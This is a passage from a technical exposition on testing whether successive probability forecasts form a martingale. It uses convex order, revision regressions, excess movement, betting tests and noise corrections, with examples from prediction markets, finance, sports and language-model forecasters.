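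This result depends on calibration. Uncalibrated forecasts may be widely spread only because they contain random errors. Real data also contain sampling error, so Krüger and Ziegel used a statistical test of the convex order. They compared two ways of forecasting the daily volatility of American shares over 3,580 days, one based on option prices and the other on recent share-price changes. Both passed a test of calibration. Krüger and Ziegel rejected the hypothesis that the option-based forecasts were smaller in convex order, but not the opposite hypothesis. As the theory predicts, the option-based forecasts also scored better.

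### Two cases with worked numbers

Suppose that, sixty days before the target date, a forecaster gives 20% to half of the questions and 80% to the other half. Seven days before the date, half of the forecasts are 40% and half are 60%. The table gives the average of max(p − t, 0), in percentage points.

| Threshold t | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 20% and 80% | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
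| Forecasts of 40% and 60% | 30 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are lower at seven days than at sixty, so no martingale fits. A bet also shows this. At sixty days, someone buys tickets from the forecaster for 20 cents on the low questions and sells the forecaster tickets for 80 cents on the high ones. At seven days, every ticket costs 40 or 60 cents, so closing each position makes at least 20 cents, regardless of which forecasts moved to 40% and which to 60%. The violation is ten percentage points by the distance that Gerhold and Gülüm use for peacocks, since moving all the forecasts to 30% or 70% would remove it.

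The early forecasts may have been too extreme, or the forecaster may have lost information that justified them. If the events given 80% at sixty days happen 80% of the time, and those given 20% happen 20% of the time, the forecaster lost information.

Now reverse the order, so that forecasts of 40% and 60% at sixty days become 20% and 80% at seven days. The averages in the table now rise, and exactly one martingale fits. If q is the chance that a forecast of 40% goes to 80%, the martingale condition is

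80q + 20(1 − q) = 40,

which gives q = 1/3. By symmetry, a third of the forecasts of 60% must fall to 20%. A third of all the questions therefore cross 50%.

Other forecasters can have the same marginals without satisfying the martingale condition.

| Share of questions that cross 50% | Average later forecast after 40% | Average later forecast after 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| One third | 40% | 60% |
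| All | 80% | 20% |

If no forecasts cross 50%, anyone can predict that each will move further from 50%. If they all cross, anyone can predict that each will end up on the other side. Both forecasters pass the convex-order test, although their revisions are completely predictable.

### Why finance needs transport theory more than forecasting does

In finance, analysts have to consider every martingale that fits the marginals because option prices give them nothing else, but a forecast log often contains every forecast made on each question. We can then count how many questions had forecasts that crossed 50%. Tests that regress revisions on earlier forecasts, or add up squared revisions, also use the links between forecasts on the same question.

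Transport theory is still useful when we can't match forecasts for the same question across dates. A published report may contain only a histogram of forecasts at each lead time, or researchers may have drawn a fresh random sample of questions for each date. Suppose the forecasts at sixty days are 40% or 60%, with equal chances, and those at seven days are 20%, 50% or 80%, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are the prices in the 90/110 example with 50 subtracted from each, so the same calculation shows that if the forecasts are a martingale, at most one question in twelve can go from 40% to 80%. If we learned from another source that one in ten did, we would know that the forecasts were not a martingale.

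### What outcomes add

A forecast path ends with the outcome, when the probability becomes 0 or 1. But comparing the distribution of forecasts with the distribution of outcomes checks only whether their means match.

The reason is that, for any convex function φ and any probability p,

φ(p) ≤ (1 − p) φ(0) + p φ(1).

When we average this inequality over all the questions, the right-hand side becomes the average of φ over the outcomes, provided the mean forecast equals the share of events that happened. The outcomes are then larger than the forecasts in convex order, however the forecasts are distributed.

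In both cases above, the forecasts at each date pass this test if half of the events happen. They would pass even if the events given 20% happened 80% of the time and those given 80% happened 20% of the time. To detect that, we must link each forecast to its own outcome. The forecasts are calibrated under the only martingale coupling of forecasts and outcomes, so checking this link is the usual test of calibration. Comparing forecasts at two lead times can reveal a problem much earlier. In the first case, we knew a week before the target date that no martingale fitted.

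### How often a forecast can climb

With whole forecast paths, we can check whether extreme movements occur too often. If a coherent forecaster starts at p, the probability that the forecast ever reaches a higher level c is at most p/c.

To prove this, suppose we buy a ticket for p, sell it if its price reaches c, and otherwise keep it until the question is settled. Because the price is a martingale, we receive p on average under any selling rule that doesn't use knowledge of the future, including this one. We receive at least c whenever the price reaches c, and never less than zero, so c times the probability of reaching c is at most p.

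A forecast that starts at 10% should therefore reach 50% on at most a fifth of questions. The same argument applies to the probability that an event won't happen, so a forecast that starts at 90% should fall to 50% at most a fifth of the time. A forecast that starts at 50% should reach 90% at most 5/9 of the time, and the event should then fail to happen in at most a tenth of those cases. So the forecast should reach 90% for an event that never happens on at most 5.6% of questions that start at 50%.

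A forecast that starts at p has at most a p/c chance of ever reaching a higher value c, and exactly that chance if it can't jump past c and ends at 0 or 1. Aldous used this to study elections with many candidates. If every candidate's price starts below b cents, the expected number whose price ever reaches b is 100/b. Suppose a trader buys a ticket on each candidate when their price reaches b. Exactly one ticket will pay 100 cents, and the expected profit is zero, so the expected total cost is 100 cents. Each ticket costs b cents, so the expected number of tickets is 100/b.

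So many candidates rose and fell in the contest for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination that commentators looked for special explanations. Aldous compared the candidates' highest prices on the prediction market Intrade with the theory.

| Price reached, in cents | Expected number of candidates | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 16.6 | 6 | 9 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 10 |

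Aldous also counted falls from 20 cents to 10. Buying at 20 and selling at 10, as often as the prices allow, loses 10 cents per fall and makes 80 cents on the eventual winner. If the prices are a martingale, the expected profit is zero, so the expected number of falls is eight. There were seven. One contest is weak evidence that the prices were a martingale, but it gave no reason to think they moved too much. The comparison is least reliable at low prices. To sell a ticket for 3 cents, a trader had to keep the other 97 on deposit, so the prices of unlikely candidates tended to be too high.

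### Variance bounds

Since x² is a convex function, the convex order implies that the variance of forecasts cannot fall as the target date approaches. Economists have tested rules of this kind for decades.

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*, applied one to the stock market. Suppose that a share price p is the best forecast of p\*, the value today of all the dividends that the company will later pay. The forecast error p\* − p must be uncorrelated with p, because otherwise one could use p to improve the forecast. The variances therefore add up:

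var(p\*) = var(p) + var(p\* − p).

The price should therefore vary no more than the value it forecasts. After adjusting for inflation and long-run growth, Shiller found that the Standard and Poor's index had a standard deviation of 50.1 from 1871 to 1979, compared with 9.0 for the value of the later dividends. The Dow Jones index varied thirteen times as much as the value of its later dividends.

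This does not prove that investors forecast dividends badly. Share prices also depend on the interest rate that investors use to discount future dividends, which Shiller assumed was constant. That rate would have to range from about −4% to 13.5% after inflation to explain the price changes in the Standard and Poor's index. Investors may also have reasonably feared disasters that never happened. A statistical objection is that tests like Shiller's reject too often in small samples, partly because p\* changes so slowly that even a century of data can understate its variance. *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility* (1986) instead used a bound on the response of prices to news, which does not require prices or dividends to have a stable long-run distribution. The variance still exceeded the bound by a factor of up to twenty, or about 4.5 in standard deviation.

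A probability forecast involves no discount rate, so that explanation would not apply. But Shiller's comparison is useless for yes-or-no questions, because the outcomes have the largest possible variance for their mean. We have to compare forecasts made at different lead times instead. Patton and Timmermann (2011) do this for economic quantities in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*. They point out that the test needs no data on outcomes, which is helpful in economics because statisticians may revise the official figures for years.

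They examined the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts from 1981 to 2000. Forecasts of the GDP deflator, a measure of inflation, varied more when made further ahead, and a formal test rejected the bound. The variance of consumer-price inflation forecasts first rose and then fell as the lead time increased. When they combined this test with several others, they rejected rational forecasting for both inflation series and for economic growth, although some of the individual rejections disappeared when they added ten more quarters of data.

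Krüger and Ziegel report a similar pattern in a survey of professional forecasters from 1984 to 2018. The standard deviation of inflation forecasts was 0.92 for the current quarter and 1.01 four quarters ahead. The difference is small, but in theory the current-quarter forecasts should vary more. The early forecasts were also too extreme. When two forecasts made four quarters ahead differed by one percentage point, actual inflation differed by only 0.67 points on average.

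Forecasts can break the variance bound even when calibrated at every lead time. In an example from Patton and Timmermann, each value of a quantity is 0.1 times the previous value, plus 0.8 times the value before that, plus a random shock. A forecaster uses only the latest value, multiplied by the number that works best for each lead time. The best multiplier is 0.5 for one period ahead and 0.85 for two, so the two-period forecasts, which are made earlier, vary more. The later forecast is worse because it ignores the older value, which the earlier forecast used. An AI system that begins a new search for every forecast could lose information in the same way.

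The variance test also misses many faults. If a forecaster adds random errors of the same size at every lead time, all the variances rise equally and their order stays the same. Random differences between runs of a language model could easily be errors of this kind. In simulations with 100 observations, Patton and Timmermann found that the test had little power against equal-sized errors. When the errors grew with the lead time, the test detected them in 45% of simulations with four lead times and in all simulations with eight. Passing the test also doesn't show that forecasts are accurate. Patton and Timmermann note that perfectly consistent forecasts of an artificial series, unrelated to the real one, would pass.

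### One day's forecasts for several target dates

So far we have compared forecasts of the same target made on different dates. Forecasts made on a single day for several target dates do not have to be in convex order.

Suppose a city's temperature is 10 degrees above normal today, and that each day's difference from normal is 0.8 times the previous day's plus a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The chance that the temperature will be above normal is 95% tomorrow, 76% in three days and 55% in ten. If the city were instead 10 degrees below normal today, the chances would be 5%, 24% and 45%. If we collect such forecasts over many days, those for tomorrow are widely spread, while those for ten days ahead cluster around 50%. The spread shrinks as the target date moves further away, even though every forecast gives the correct probability.

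The distribution of the quantity itself can also become narrower. For example, a warehouse might refill its stock to exactly 1,000 units on the first day of every quarter. Today's forecast for the last day of this quarter might range from 100 to 600 units, while today's forecast for the next day is 1,000 with certainty. The mean is higher and the spread is zero, so no martingale can have these two distributions.

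Option prices behave differently because a trader can buy a share on the first expiry date and keep it until the second, which makes a violation of the convex order profitable. Nobody can buy Tuesday's temperature and deliver it on Friday. But a ticket on Friday's temperature can be traded on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so its price must be a martingale.

We can sometimes compare lead times across different target dates, but only by assuming that the questions are alike. Patton and Timmermann illustrate the risk with American economic growth, which became much steadier around 1984. A forecast made in 1982 for 1983 could have a larger expected error than one made on the same day for 1985, although its lead time was two years shorter. Following the same targets over time avoids this problem. The spread of ForecastBench's same-day forecasts across target dates tests the martingale condition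 only if we assume that the questions are alike.

### Deadlines

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so the probability must not fall as the deadline moves later. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% for 2030 and 35% for 2035, and will buy or sell tickets at those prices that pay $1 if the event happens by the deadline. Someone can sell the forecaster the 2030 ticket for 40 cents, buy the 2035 ticket for 35 cents and keep at least five cents, because the 2035 ticket pays whenever the 2030 ticket does.

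To be consistent, probabilities for a single event only have to rise with the deadline, because the increase between two deadlines is the chance that the event first happens between them. The current forecast has to equal the expected value of the next one only when both are for the same deadline. A forecaster who answers the same set of deadline questions every month has to meet both conditions.

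We can extend the rule to quantities that only grow, such as the total number of rockets launched. The forecaster gives a distribution of the total for each date, and the chance of exceeding any given number must never fall from one date to the next. Mathematicians say that such distributions increase in stochastic order. For any family of distributions that does, there is a Markov process that has them as its marginals and never decreases along any path. *The Markov-Quantile Process Attached to a Family of Marginals* (Boubel and Juillet, 2018) presents this result as an analogue of Kellerer's theorem.

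The proof is short if we don't require the Markov property. We draw a number u uniformly from between 0 and 1 and, at each date, take the u-quantile of the total. If the distributions increase in stochastic order, this quantile never falls over time.

The short construction does not always give a Markov process. Suppose the total is 0 or 1 with equal chances after one year, certainly 1 after two years, and 1 or 2 with equal chances after three. The construction gives the paths 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 2. Both paths are at 1 after two years, but the next value depends on where the path began. In a Markov process, the next value would be 1 or 2 with equal chances, regardless of the starting point. With finitely many dates, we can build a Markov process by linking each date only to the next. Boubel and Juillet showed how to choose the dates so that these processes converge to a Markov process as the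 number of dates grows, for any family of distributions on the real line.

Questions with a moving deadline follow neither rule. If an event has a 7% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens "within the next five years" is 30% today and will still be 30% next year if it hasn't happened by then. If the deadline is instead fixed at five years from now, the yearly forecasts would be 30%, 25%, 20%, 14% and 7% for as long as the event doesn't happen. Repeating 30% every year is therefore coherent only when the deadline moves, so anyone testing a forecast record needs to know the exact wording of each question.

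### Medians and log-odds

Forecasters often summarise their beliefs with a median, such as the year by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. A coherent forecaster's successive medians need not form a martingale.

Suppose a technology will arrive in either 2030 or 2050, and a forecaster gives 2030 a 60% chance, so the median is 2030. Next month, a test result will raise this chance to 80% or lower it to 40%, with equal probability. The median will then be 2030 after good news and 2050 after bad news, which average 2040. We can therefore predict that the median will rise by ten years on average, even though the forecaster is coherent. The mean arrival year is a martingale. It is 2038 today and will become 2034 or 2042, which average 2038.

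The probability of arrival by 2030 is a martingale too, so when a forecaster gives an entire distribution, one remedy is to track the probability that the quantity will be below a fixed threshold. Foster and Stine base their tests on such probabilities, and one can use several thresholds at once.

Log-odds cause a similar problem. Forecasters often prefer to use log(p/(1 − p)), which separates 98% from 99% much more clearly than 50% from 51%. Suppose a forecast of 80% is equally likely to rise to 90% or fall to 70%. The log-odds are 1.39 now and will be 2.20 or 0.85, which average 1.52. Above 50%, the log-odds are a convex function of the probability, so small revisions raise them on average. Below 50%, the function is concave, so small revisions lower them on average. A test that used log-odds would therefore show a coherent forecaster's opinions predictably becoming more extreme, even though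 the probabilities have no such drift.

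## Testing whether recorded forecasts form a martingale

When a log links the successive forecasts of each question, we can test the martingale condition on the revisions themselves. Write p for a forecast and p′ for the next forecast of the same event. If the forecasts are a martingale, then

E[f × (p′ − p)] = 0

for every f that depends only on what the forecaster knew when giving p. No data set is large enough to check every f, so anyone designing a test has to choose one or a few. The choice determines which faults the test can detect.

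### Regressing revisions on earlier forecasts

The simplest choice is the forecast itself. We fit the line

p′ − p = a + b p + error

and check whether a and b are zero. The slope b is the martingale score. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which is entrenchment. If it is negative, forecasters tend to take back their more extreme forecasts, which is overreaction.

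In the previous section's example, equal numbers of 40% and 60% forecasts later become 20% or 80%. If no forecast crosses 50%, every 60% rises by 20 points and every 40% falls by 20, so the slope of the change against the initial forecast is 40/20 = 2. If they all cross, the slope is −4. If a third of each group crosses, as a martingale requires, the slope is zero.

Foster and Stine extend the regression to changes over longer periods and to several earlier forecasts at once. Any forecast made at or before the start of the change can serve as a predictor, and all the coefficients should be zero. Another common predictor is the previous revision. It is good at detecting a mistake that the forecaster corrects exactly one step later, but the result depends on the step length.

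These regressions need standard errors that allow for unequal variances, because most revisions are small when the target date is far away and large when it is near. The textbook formulas assume equal variances. Augenblick and Rabin simulated coherent forecasters and tested for correlation between successive revisions. With 100 paths, a textbook test at the 5% level wrongly rejected coherence 67% of the time. Tests that allow for unequal variances wrongly rejected it about 5% of the time, as they should.

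### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin choose f = 2p − 1, which leads to a result with a simple interpretation. The movement of a path is the sum of its squared revisions. The uncertainty of a forecast is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a single revision, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′),

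as we can check by multiplying out. When the forecaster gives p, the factor 2p − 1 is already known and the expected value of p − p′ is zero, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. Adding up the revisions in a path shows that expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction over any period. If the path ends with the outcome, no uncertainty remains, so the expected total movement is p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the first forecast.

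The bet on two heads starts at 25%, so its expected movement should be 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast moves from 25% to 50% and then to 100% or 0%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If it lands tails, the forecast falls to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16. Uncertainty rises from 3/16 to 1/4 if the first coin lands heads, but on average it falls at each toss by that toss's expected movement.

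Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction. It is positive when forecasts tend to return towards 50% and negative when they tend to move away from it. If the average forecast is 50%, excess movement equals −2b times the variance of the forecasts, so it has the opposite sign to the martingale score.

| Share of forecasts that cross 50% | Martingale score | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
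|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| One third | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All | −4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The rule depends on squaring the revisions, because the absolute revisions of a coherent forecast can add up to any total if it moves in many tiny steps. A similar identity holds if we measure uncertainty by entropy, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A move from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes the sum of squares.

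### The limits for a single path

One path can be enough to reject coherence. If a coherent forecast starts at 50% and ends with the outcome, its expected movement is 1/4. Movement is never negative, so if it exceeded 5 more than 5% of the time, its average would exceed 0.05 × 5 = 1/4. A movement above 5 therefore rejects coherence at the 5% level, whatever news the forecaster was following.

Augenblick and Rabin lower this cut-off by bounding the variance of the movement. No squared revision exceeds 1, and the expected remaining movement is never more than 1/4, so the variance is below 5/16 and the cut-off falls to 2.69. A longer argument lowers it to 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the best possible cut-off is about 1.31. If a forecast swings between 40% and 60%, each swing adds 0.04 to its movement, so it would need 125 swings to reach the first cut-off and 52 to reach 2.07.

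These cut-offs are cautious because they allow for every possible pattern of news. If the news consists of independent signals that are each right 75% of the time, only 5% of paths have a movement above about 0.65.

There is no corresponding test for too little movement on one path. Suppose a politician will win an election unless a scandal breaks in the next 100 days. The risk of a scandal is small and the same every day, and the chance that none breaks is 50%. If none breaks, the forecast climbs in tiny steps from 50% to 100%, and its movement is only about 0.003. Movement this small occurs half the time, but the average is still 1/4 because a scandal produces one large fall.

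### Pooling many paths

With many paths, we can average the excess movement over all n revisions, multiply by √n and divide by the standard deviation. If the forecaster is coherent and has correct beliefs about the evidence, the result is approximately a standard normal variable in large samples, so we reject this hypothesis at the 5% level when the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The questions can differ in their starting forecasts and amounts of news, and the forecasts can be daily, weekly or irregular. Even a forecaster who chooses when to update satisfies the identity over the whole path, provided we add the outcome at the end.

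The number of revisions is a poor guide to whether the sample is large enough. The politician's quiet path has 100 revisions, nearly all with a small negative excess, and a naive test would strongly reject the martingale hypothesis. Augenblick and Rabin simulated more than 300,000 mixtures of possible revisions and recommend using the test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 12 resolved questions with forecasts that start at 50%, or about 33 with forecasts that start at 10%.

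They also report average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justifies. To interpret such ratios, they simulated forecasters who start at 50%, receive 20 signals that are each right 75% of the time, and then learn the truth. The forecasters make errors in the log-odds.

| Error at each step | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Gives new evidence 85% of its proper weight | 0.84 |
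| Gives new evidence 115% of its proper weight | 1.16 |
| Keeps 95% of the previous log-odds | 1.14 |
| Keeps 75% of the previous log-odds | 2.44 |
| Inflates the previous log-odds to 125% | 0.90 |

Forgetting a little of the previous forecast at every step therefore has a large effect, while exaggerating it has a small one. In similar simulations with 100 paths, the excess-movement test had a 70% chance of detecting a forecaster who kept 95% of the log-odds at each step, compared with 24% for the best test based on earlier revisions. With ten paths, the excess-movement test's chance was only 9%.

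### Forecasts of a whole distribution

When forecasts give a full probability distribution for a quantity, Foster and Stine test how the probability that the quantity will be at or below a fixed threshold changes over time. They call the path of this probability a threshold martingale. If the threshold is the 75th percentile of the first distribution, every path starts at 75% and its expected total movement is 3/16, or 0.1875, regardless of when news about each quantity arrives. In 250 simulated series, the average total was 0.179, with a standard error of 0.02.

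Foster and Stine applied the method to professional basketball, using scores recorded every 15 seconds in 4,622 games. Before anyone knows which team is at home, each team has a 50% chance of winning, so the expected movement is 0.25. Their crudest model, which gives a five-point lead the same weight in the first minute as in the last, had an average movement of 0.437 on a test season. A better model, which gives leads more weight as time runs out, still averaged 0.377.

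They then reduced the excess with a martingale filter. We can write each forecast as a weighted sum of pieces of news. In a martingale, a piece of news keeps the same weight in all later forecasts, because a change in its weight would be a predictable revision. The filter replaces each piece's changing weights with their average. For example, if an early basket first moves the forecast by 20 points but later contributes only 10, its contribution to the filtered forecasts is 15 throughout.

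This cannot increase the expected squared error summed over the path. If the correct contribution in the example is 12 points, the original errors are 8 and −2, and their squares sum to 68. The filtered errors are both 3, and their squares sum to 18. Whatever the correct contribution is, averaging never increases this sum. On the test season, the filter cut the movement from 0.377 to 0.253 and the mean squared error from 0.1598 to 0.1589. The gain in accuracy is very small, though statistically significant. The filter sometimes produces forecasts below 0% or above 100%, and Foster and Stine have no proof that it always reduces excess movement.

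### Departures that a straight line misses

Suppose forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% are equally common. By the next date, the 20% and 80% forecasts rise by 5 points on average, and the 50% forecasts fall by 10. These revisions are predictable, but the martingale score and the average excess movement are both zero because the effects at 20% and 80% cancel.

Blanchet, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Martingale Projections via the Adapted Wasserstein Distance*, developed a test that detects any such departure, given enough data. They measure how far a pair of forecasts X and Y is from the nearest martingale pair, and prove that the distance is

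E| X − E[Y | X] |,

the average size of the predictable revision. In the example it is (5 + 10 + 5)/3, or about 6.7 percentage points.

The result depends on which distance is used. Suppose a forecaster gives 50.1% to events that happen and 49.9% to events that don't. Under the ordinary Wasserstein distance, this is almost identical to a coherent forecaster who gives 50% to everything and then learns the outcomes. But the 0.2-point difference between the two forecasts reveals the outcome. The adapted distance accounts for what each forecast reveals about the next, and gives a gap of 49.9 points.

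If the forecasts can take any value, each early forecast may appear only once in the data. The average of the later forecasts that follow it is then a single observation, so even a perfect martingale seems to have predictable revisions. Blanchet and colleagues solve this by adding the same random noise to both forecasts in a pair, which blurs together pairs with similar early forecasts. For many kinds of noise, including normal noise, the noisy pair is a martingale exactly when the original pair is.

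The test also works for forecasts of several events at once. A forecaster's probability of a recession might be unpredictable from its own past but always follow last week's probability of a banking crisis. Testing one question at a time would miss this pattern.

### Betting against the forecaster

We can also test a forecaster by trading at the forecaster's own prices. A tester starts with one dollar and buys or sells tickets on the events, never risking more than the current capital. If the forecasts are a martingale, every bet has an expected profit of zero, so the capital is a martingale too. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) calls it a test martingale and traces the idea to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. Ville proved that the chance of the capital ever reaching k dollars is at most 1/k. The limit on how often a forecast can climb from p to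 c is this result applied to a tester who spends the dollar on tickets and holds them. A tester who turns one dollar into 20 can therefore reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are a martingale at the 5% level.

To look for overreaction, the tester can sell tickets when the forecast is above 50% and buy them when it is below, so that each revision multiplies the capital by

1 + 4(2p − 1)(p − p′).

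The profit is proportional to the excess movement. The multiplier is never below 1/2, so the tester cannot go bankrupt. If a forecast starts at 80% and alternates between 80% and 60%, each fall multiplies the capital by 1.48 and each rise by 0.84. The capital passes 20 dollars at the thirteenth fall, after 25 revisions and a total movement of 1. The simplest single-path cut-off for this forecast is a total movement of 0.16/0.05 = 3.2, which would take 80 revisions to reach.

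The tester must choose each bet before seeing the next forecast but may stop at any time. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly until it rejects produces false alarms. Because capital can fall again, the highest value so far exaggerates the evidence, as Shafer and colleagues point out. A peak of 20 dollars still gives a p-value of 1/20, but if the tester now has only 4 dollars, the current evidence against the forecasts is much weaker.

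### Revisions and accuracy

If forecasts are a martingale that ends with the outcome, their revisions determine how much their accuracy improves. Let p be an early forecast, q a later one and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

(y − p)² = (y − q)² + (q − p)² + 2(y − q)(q − p).

When the forecaster gives q, the revision q − p is known and the expected value of y − q is zero, so the last term averages to zero. The early Brier score therefore equals the later Brier score plus the mean squared revision. In the rain example, the television bulletin lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.24, and the mean squared revision is 0.01.

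A coherent forecaster who gives p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is also the uncertainty of the forecast. The movement identity is thus a version of this result that uses the forecaster's expected score instead of the actual one. It can be tested without outcomes, but the test misses some faults that outcomes reveal. If it rains half the time whatever the bulletin predicts, the later forecasts score 0.26, so the revisions made the forecasts worse. The excess movement between Monday and Tuesday is still zero, as it is for any revision that starts at 50%.

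### People, an algorithm and betting prices

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three large collections of forecasts, adding the outcome to the end of each path.

| Forecasts | Years | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, on geopolitical events | 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball website's algorithm | 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
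| Betfair, a betting exchange, during sports matches | 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers moved their forecasts 20% too much. Most had professional or academic connections, and the organisers paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The tendency to move forecasts too much seems to be a stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

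The FanGraphs algorithm's forecasts moved about 7% too little, a small deviation but, with so many games, a highly statistically significant one. The algorithm estimates a team's chance of winning from past games in the same situation. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that baseball may have changed since those games, or that the algorithm may discard useful information. For instance, if it uses only the current score, it ignores how the teams reached it.

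The Betfair ratio was 1.05, and it fell to 1.01 without the smallest trades. But a ratio near one can hide errors in opposite directions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) divided the matches into 24 periods and compared movement with uncertainty reduction in each. Prices moved too much early in a match, when little news arrived, and too little near the end, when news was more decisive. A regression of average movement on average uncertainty reduction should have an intercept of zero and a slope of one. In all five sports the intercept was positive, and the slopes ranged from 0.81 to 0.95.

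Options on the S&P 500 share index showed a stronger version of the same pattern, with a slope of 0.68, or 0.73 after an adjustment for traders' attitudes to risk. In an experiment with playing cards, where Augenblick and colleagues knew the correct answers, people also overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, with the switch at signals that were right about 64% of the time. A good overall ratio is therefore weak evidence of coherence unless the ratio is also good at different distances from the target date.

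### Noise that looks like overreaction

Recorded forecasts often contain random errors from typos, rounding or differences between runs of the same AI system. Suppose each recorded forecast is the forecaster's true belief plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². An error that raises today's forecast lowers the next revision by the same amount, because the next forecast probably won't repeat it. Even a perfectly coherent forecaster will therefore seem to overreact.

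*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* derives the bias in the martingale score. For a coherent forecaster in a large sample, the measured slope is

−σ² / (Var(p) + σ²),

where Var(p) is the variance of the true beliefs. The noise also adds 2σ² to the excess movement of each revision, as Augenblick and Rabin had shown. Murphy's repeated runs of one language model on the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.094. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25, noise of that size gives a slope of −0.12 and an excess movement of 0.018 per revision. That is more than the 0.014 in the human data. With Murphy's running summary, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.030, the figures would be −0.014 and 0.002.

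The biochemical study corrects the slope with the forecast before last. Its estimate is

Cov(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, pₜ₋₁) / Cov(pₜ, pₜ₋₁).

The error in pₜ₋₁ does not appear in pₜ or pₜ₊₁, so it no longer creates a false link between forecasts and revisions. The correction for excess movement relies on successive revisions sharing one error with opposite signs. Their product therefore averages −σ² for a coherent forecaster, and −2 times this average estimates the bias to subtract. In the study's simulation of a rational agent with added noise, the corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. Neither corrected value differed significantly from zero.

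Both corrections assume that errors on different dates are independent, so they fail if a system misreads the same document every week. The corrections can also remove real faults. A forecaster who jumps by ten points at every headline and returns to the previous level the next day leaves the same record as one with random errors. Whether to correct for such jumps depends on the purpose of the test. Someone studying the system's underlying beliefs may want to remove them, but a user who acts on the published forecasts is affected by them. Averaging k independent runs on each date reduces the noise directly, lowering its variance to σ²/k.

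Noise cannot easily explain the human results. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, when the true belief is 50%, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to produce a ratio of 1.2. In most of their simulations, rounding raised or lowered the ratio only slightly, although rounding to the nearest 10% raised one ratio to 1.09.

### Questions that share news

Forecasts on related questions can move together, and a hundred people may revise their forecasts on the same question after the same report. If we treat these revisions as independent, the standard errors will be far too small. The human data contain 593,218 forecasts but only 291 events, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for correlation within each event and within each forecaster, but this adjustment may still miss links between events. Foster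 and Stine leave open how to test for significance when paths are dependent.

In a betting test, the tester can divide the capital among all the open questions and bet on them simultaneously, even if the questions are related. If the forecasts form a martingale, each bet has an expected profit of zero given everything known at the time. Ville's limit on false rejections therefore holds however closely the questions are related, although shared news still makes the capital more volatile.

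### Deadline questions

The forecast probability that an event will happen by a fixed deadline should drift down for as long as the event hasn't happened. In the earlier example of an event with a 7% chance each year, the forecast falls from 30% to 0% over five years without the event. About 70% of paths look like this. On these paths, every revision is downward, and the total movement is only 0.019, although uncertainty falls by 0.21. Taken alone, they would suggest that the forecaster changes opinion far too slowly and always in the same direction.

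On the other 30% of paths the event happens, the forecast jumps to 100%, and the movement averages 0.65. The average over all paths is 0.21, as it should be. We therefore need to keep settled questions in the sample and to have enough questions for some of the jumps to have occurred. With rare events this may take a very large sample. If 50 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 60% chance that none will, and the record will contain only downward drift.

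### Expected values without a known scale

Coherent forecasts of an expected value also form a martingale, but we cannot tell from their movement alone whether they move too much. For example, a forecast of a company's profit, in millions, might go back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the forecast were a probability, this would be almost impossible for a coherent forecaster. But if the final profit will be either 1,000 or −1,000, the forecast can rise from 0.01 to 0.99 with probability 99.9% and otherwise fall to −1,000, which keeps its mean at 0.01. Similarly, it can fall from 0.99 to 0.01 with probability 99.9% and otherwise rise to 1,000. All hundred moves then occur with a probability of about 91%.

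Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any path of expected values, some coherent forecaster would produce it with probability arbitrarily close to one. This isn't true of probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. We can test expected values if we also have the forecaster's variance, because expected movement equals the expected fall in that variance. We can also test them if the quantity must lie between L and U, because expected movement is then at most (U − v)(v − L), where v is the first forecast. Otherwise, we can test the forecaster's probabilities that the quantity exceeds given thresholds.

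### What a rejection means

Even a coherent forecaster can make predictable revisions if its model of the world is mistaken. Rejecting the martingale hypothesis is therefore evidence against the joint assumption that the forecaster is coherent and that its beliefs about the evidence are correct.

In the two-coin bet, suppose the forecaster believes the coins are fair, but they land heads 60% of the time. A movement of 5/16 then occurs on 60% of paths instead of 50%, and the average movement is 0.2125, which is 13% more than 3/16. If the coins land heads only 40% of the time, the average movement is 13% less than 3/16. With enough bets, we would reject the martingale hypothesis in both cases.

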